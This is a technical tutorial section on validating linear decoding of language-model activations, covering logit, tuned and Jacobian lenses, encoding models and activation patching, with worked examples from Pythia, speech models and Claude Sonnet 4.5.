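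## Checking a decoded result with output readouts, encoding models and interventions

Suppose a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet", and a linear decoder recovers from the activation at "cabinet" that the subject is plural. Even if the decoder passes every applicable test against chance, we still don't know whether the model's output layer can use this information, how much of the activation the information accounts for, or whether changing it would change the verb the model writes. Output readouts, encoding models and interventions address these questions respectively, and each can fail in a different way.

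### The output layer as a ready-made decoder

The logit lens applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell^t) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^t)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output table, with one row per token in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies before using that table, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing, and computing it requires no labels or fitting.

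The lens compares "are" with "is" by taking the dot product of the rescaled activation and the difference between two rows of the table, $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$. Suppose the rescaled activation is $(v, 0.5)$, where $v$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the row difference is $(0, 1)$. The score is then 0.5 for every sentence, so the lens always picks "are" and is right half the time. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ is always right. If the row difference were $(1, 0)$, the lens would also always be right, with the same activations.

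A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the activation has coordinates, so almost any change in the activation will alter some scores. But a change that shifts thousands of scores slightly won't put a recognisable word at the top of the list. Another problem is that early layers may encode a concept along different directions from the ones the model's output table uses.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a fitted translation for each layer:

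$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell^t) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell^t + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This needs only unlabelled text. But the translation can use anything that correlates with the final prediction, so it may show the answer at a layer where the model is still computing an intermediate step.

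Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this problem with the tuned lens and propose a different translation. Their Jacobian lens replaces $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ with $J_\ell h$, where

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^t}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at position $t$ affects the last layer's vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over positions and a thousand texts. The top words on the list are therefore the ones the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

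A blog post, *J-Space* (2026), compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. This is a single prompt, but it shows how much the choice of lens can affect the decoded result.

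### A probe far ahead of the output in Pythia

*Learning to Read Out* reports a large disagreement between a probe and the model's own output in copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The task was to choose between "is" and "are" after prompts like the one about the keys, with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. The probe used the activation immediately before the output table, so the probe and the model's output were based on the same vector.

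By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was close to its ceiling, but the model's own choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Prompts that shared a noun stayed in the same fold. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers in place of activations, scored near chance. The same early gap appeared in a smaller Pythia model.

This case is unusually clear because the readout is the model's actual output. A decoder can extract subject number at that stage, but the model can't have been using it to choose the verb.

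Why the output lagged is less clear. The paper's main explanation is that the model also has to learn its output table, which can lag behind the activations. To test this, the researchers applied tables from other stages of training to the same activations. A later table did help predict ordinary text. The table from training step 1000 lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 by 1.50 nats, a large improvement. But for subject number in Pythia-6.9B at step 512, even the best intermediate table was at chance. So a late table can't be the whole explanation. The activations must also have had to change before those tables could express number.

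The researchers also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output table learned, this time using whether the next token was common or rare as the target. The slower the table learned, the larger the early gap between probe and output. The gap closed by training step 1024 in every run except the slowest, where it closed by step 2048. These results support the explanation for this target, though the researchers trained each version only once.

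### The same speech activations read in three ways

Sternberg and colleagues' work on speech models shows how much a conclusion can depend on the readout. Besides using the logit lens and linear probes, they compared speech activations with activations from written text. For each word and layer, they averaged the model's activations over written occurrences of the word, then ranked the words by the cosine similarity of these averages to a speech activation.

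For the paper's strongest model, the table gives the share of words that reached the top ten at any layer and any time step within the spoken word. The test prompts were short synthetic statements of fact, and the natural speech came from seven collections of recordings.

| Method | Current word, test prompts | Current word, natural speech | Next word, test prompts | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
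| Logit lens | 62% | 72% | 24% | 27% |
| Nearest written words | 68% | 40% | 41% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 88% | 89% | 31% | 57% |

Searching for a word across many layers and time steps can turn it up by chance, so the researchers ran the same search for distractor words of similar frequency. These appeared much less often with all three methods. The current word is easier to recover than the next one with every method, but the methods' other results mostly differ. The similarity method does better than the logit lens on the test prompts but much worse on natural speech. The probe is worse than the similarity method at finding the next word in the test prompts, perhaps because the researchers trained it on natural speech.

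Only the logit lens gives probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary, which contains both speech units and text. In one model, speech units dominated the first two or three layers, text dominated from there to about layer 25, and speech units dominated again in the last few layers. This model's output alone would have shown no text.

The researchers then used the logit lens alone to compare training methods. Some models were trained partly on sequences that switch between speech and text. The lens found the current word 49% of the time when these sequences made up one-third of the training data, but only 2.7% of the time when they made up five-sixths. The researchers suggest that too much of this material weakens the model's internal transcription. But a model could also represent the words along directions that its output table doesn't use. A linear probe on the models with low rates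 would help distinguish these explanations.

### A lag that steering shortened

The logit lens can also produce a time course. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied it to PersonaPlex, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. At each time step, they computed the probability that an intermediate activation assigned to the user's next sound.

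When the user spoke while the model was silent, this probability rose almost immediately. When the user interrupted the model, the probability stayed low for seven or eight time steps, about 0.6 seconds. The researchers interpret the delay as the model remaining in a speaking state and missing the start of the interruption. As they define it, the probability comes from a softmax that covers both the user's sounds and the model's own, so a strong prediction of the model's own speech could lower it even if the activation contained plenty of information about the user.

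Their follow-up experiment strengthens the interpretation. They computed the difference between activations in the listening and speaking states, and added it to the model's activations at the start of each interruption. The interrupting questions put the crucial word first, as in "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" Correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and the share of answers that mentioned the first word rose from 40% to 72%.

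### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study which of its representations a model can report. Their title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity enters a shared workspace and becomes available for speech and reasoning. They argue that language models have something functionally similar, but take no position on whether the models have experiences. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

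Each token has its own direction in the Jacobian lens. The researchers approximate an activation with a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the result its J-space component. This component explained at most 10% of the variance of activations beyond what random directions explained.

To test whether the J-space mattered for verbal report, they computed a vector for each of many concepts and split it into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest at the same strength. Some of this difference follows from how the J-space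 is defined, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

Tests with intermediate steps that the model never mentions are less circular. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The researchers put the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_a]$, computed the activation's coordinates along them as $c = V^\dagger h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse), and exchanged the two numbers:

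$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. If the coordinates were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

The researchers also made a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. Swapping only the J-space component, which accounts for 10% to 15% of that vector's variance, redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the rest redirected 28%, but only 6% when they held the J-space coordinates at their original values. The rest of the vector apparently affected answers mostly through the small part that the lens picks out.

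Another experiment shows that whether a model uses a representation can depend on the task. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four cases. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Similar tests on eight passages in different languages gave the same pattern. For the last two tasks, the model must have had information about the language in some other form.

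The lens can also miss information that a model is using. When asked to continue text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines at about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the question required the model to count the characters.

Many concepts have no single-token name, which makes them hard to find with the lens. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model has connected them. In the first third of the network, the lists are mostly uninterpretable, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the lens is the cause.

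### How much of the activation does the variable explain?

Encoding models run the regression in the opposite direction, from known variables to the activation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied this to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from several groups of features at once, such as the speaker's identity, the speech sound (phone), acoustic measurements, word vectors and grammatical labels. Then they left out one group, refitted the model, and measured how much the unexplained variance increased:

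$$\text{contribution of } g = \bigl(1 - R^2_{\text{without } g}\bigr) - \bigl(1 - R^2_{\text{all}}\bigr)$$

An encoding model puts all the variables on one scale, which decoding doesn't. In the basic wav2vec2, a decoder identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the phone with 70.3%, but these accuracies aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of classes. In the encoding model, speaker identity contributed less than phonetic or acoustic features at every layer.

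The contrast was greater in models that had been trained further. In a version trained to identify speakers, phones could still be decoded from the top layers well above the baseline, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity could be decoded but explained very little of the variance.

A decoder can recover a variable accurately even when the variable explains little of the activation's variance, because the decoder can give a large weight to a direction with little variance. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates. The first is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on a two-valued variable, and the other 99 are unrelated noise, each with variance 1. A decoder that uses the first coordinate is always right. But that coordinate has a variance of 0.01 out of a total of 99.01, so the variable explains about 0.01% of the activation's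 variance.

For a single numeric variable and linear maps in both directions, the gap can go only one way. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the variable and coordinate $j$, then, leaving aside sampling error,

$$R^2_{\text{encoding}} = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(h_j)\,\rho_j^2}{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(h_j)} \;\leq\; \max_j \rho_j^2 \;\leq\; R^2_{\text{decoding}}$$

The encoding score is a weighted average of the squared correlations, while a decoder can do at least as well as the best single coordinate.

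A variable can be important to the model even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. A later layer's weights can amplify a low-variance direction, just as a decoder's weights can. The J-space component accounted for a small part of the variance but most of the effect on Claude's answers.

Encoding models deal better with correlated variables. A decoder for grammatical category may succeed only because it recognises words that mostly belong to one category. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical features explained additional variance even when the encoding model included word vectors. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their word vectors had only 100 numbers each, and the grammatical labels might have supplied information about the words that was missing from the vectors.

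Removing one group of features at a time can also hide a real contribution. If two groups contain the same information, removing either one alone doesn't worsen the predictions, so the researchers also removed pairs. A group's measured contribution also depends on its size. Cutting the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of the original. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model.

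### Replacing an activation, or one direction of it

Neither readouts nor encoding models change what the model does. Activation patching does, by copying an activation from one run into another. For the example about the keys, the procedure is:

1. Choose two prompts of equal length that differ in the decoded variable, such as "The keys to the cabinet" (the donor) and "The key to the cabinet" (the recipient).
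2. Run the model on both, save the donor's activations, and record how much each run favours "are" over "is" as a difference in output scores.
3. Run the recipient again, but replace its activation at one layer and position with the donor's. Let the model compute everything that follows.
4. Record the new score difference and express it as a share of the gap between the two original runs.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, and for other layers and positions.

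If the donor's score difference is 2, the recipient's is −3 and the patched run's is 1, the patch has closed $(1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 80\%$ of the gap. Replacing the last layer's vector at the last position always transfers the donor's output, and replacing the starting vector at "key" just changes the input word. Patches at these locations succeed automatically, so the informative results come from the layers and positions in between.

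A whole activation contains much more than subject number. To transfer only the decoded part, we can patch along a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1:

$$h' = h + \hat{w}\hat{w}^\top (h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Removing a direction tests instead whether the model can do without the information:

1. Fit the decoder and convert its weights into a pattern, as described in the section on linear decoders. Scale the pattern to length 1 and call it $\hat{a}$.
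2. Replace each activation with $h' = h - \hat{a}\hat{a}^\top(h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation.
3. Fit a new decoder to the altered activations and check that it fails.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and measure the change in its output.
5. Repeat this with unrelated directions that have a similar variance, since removing any prominent direction may do some damage.

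Removing the direction given by the decoder's weights, instead of the pattern, can leave much of the information in place. In the earlier example, the coordinates were $s + n$ and $n$, and the decoder's weights were $(1, -1)$. Removing that direction turns both coordinates into $n + s/2$, and a new decoder can still recover $s$ with a correlation of 0.45. Removing the pattern $(1, 0)$ leaves only $n$, which carries no information about $s$. In general, removing the pattern of an unpenalised decoder leaves no linear relation with the target, although a nonlinear one may remain.

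### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

A model may have several ways to produce the same output. Suppose two attention heads each copy the subject's number to "cabinet" along different directions, and later layers favour "are" if either copy is plural. Removing just one copy doesn't change the output, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and cites work in which other parts of a network compensated when one part was removed.

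In a transformer, the backup is often at an earlier position, as patching experiments by Dai and colleagues suggested. Changing several positions together, or keeping the removed information out of all later layers, makes this error less likely.

Patching only part of an activation can cause the opposite error, where we find an effect that normal processing doesn't have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as activating alternate pathways. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second does affect the verb, but is zero in every normal sentence. If we replace the singular activation's component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the plural activation's, the singular activation changes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the model switches to "are".

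This direction looks convincing because projecting activations onto it separates singular from plural perfectly, and patching along it changes the verb. But patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect because the model doesn't use the first coordinate. An ordinary ridge decoder would give no weight to the second coordinate, since it never varies in normal text, but a method that searches for directions with large effects would tend to give it weight.

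If patching along one direction works better than replacing the whole vector, the result may not reflect the model's normal processing. The same is true if the patched activation is unlike any that the model produces by itself. Large interventions also carry this risk. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, doubling the strength of a swap increased its successes from 76 to 101 out of 192, but the extra successes are weaker evidence about normal processing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that patching results depend on the experimental design, and that some methods of searching for causal structure find it even in networks with random weights.

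### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Treatment of time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | Can a weighted sum recover the variable? | Labelled text | One decoder per time step, or one for all | Mistaking decodable information for information the model uses |
| Logit lens | What would the model predict if later layers added nothing? | Any text | Each time step separately | Treating an unreadable early layer as empty |
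| Tuned lens | Which final prediction does the activation point to? | Unlabelled text for fitting | Each time step separately | Skipping intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | Which words does the activation make likelier? | About 1,000 unlabelled texts | Averages effects on current and later positions | Missing concepts without a one-token name |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned directions are active? | Many unlabelled activations | Usually each token separately | Giving a feature too simple a label |
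| Natural language autoencoder | Which description is enough to rebuild the activation? | Unlabelled text and a lot of computing | Usually one activation at a time | Believing invented details |
| Encoding model | How much variance does the variable explain beyond others? | Text labelled for all the variables | Can include earlier or later variables | Treating a small share as unimportant |
| Whole-vector patching | Does the activation at this place affect the output? | Matched pairs of prompts | Chosen positions, with later ones recomputed | Missing an effect because of a backup route |
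| Patching or removing a direction | Does the output depend on this part of the activation? | A fitted direction and test prompts | Chosen positions, with later ones recomputed | Opening a route that the model doesn't normally use |

Once a decoder has passed its tests against chance, a sensible order is:

1. Apply the logit lens at every layer and time step. It costs almost nothing, and a clear result shows that the information is already in a form the output layer can use. If nothing recognisable appears, continue anyway.
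2. Fit an encoding model that includes the variable's main rivals, such as the current word, the preceding words and the position. If the variable adds no more than a mismatched copy from another passage would, choose texts in which the variable and its rivals vary independently, and fit the decoder again.
3. Patch the whole activation at the decoded position. If the output doesn't change, patch several earlier positions together before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.
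4. Patch only the decoded direction, and compare the effect with that of the whole activation.
5. Remove the direction, confirm that a new decoder fails, and compare the damage with that from unrelated directions.
6. Repeat the interventions for each behaviour the claim covers, because the model may use the representation to answer a question about a passage but not to continue it.
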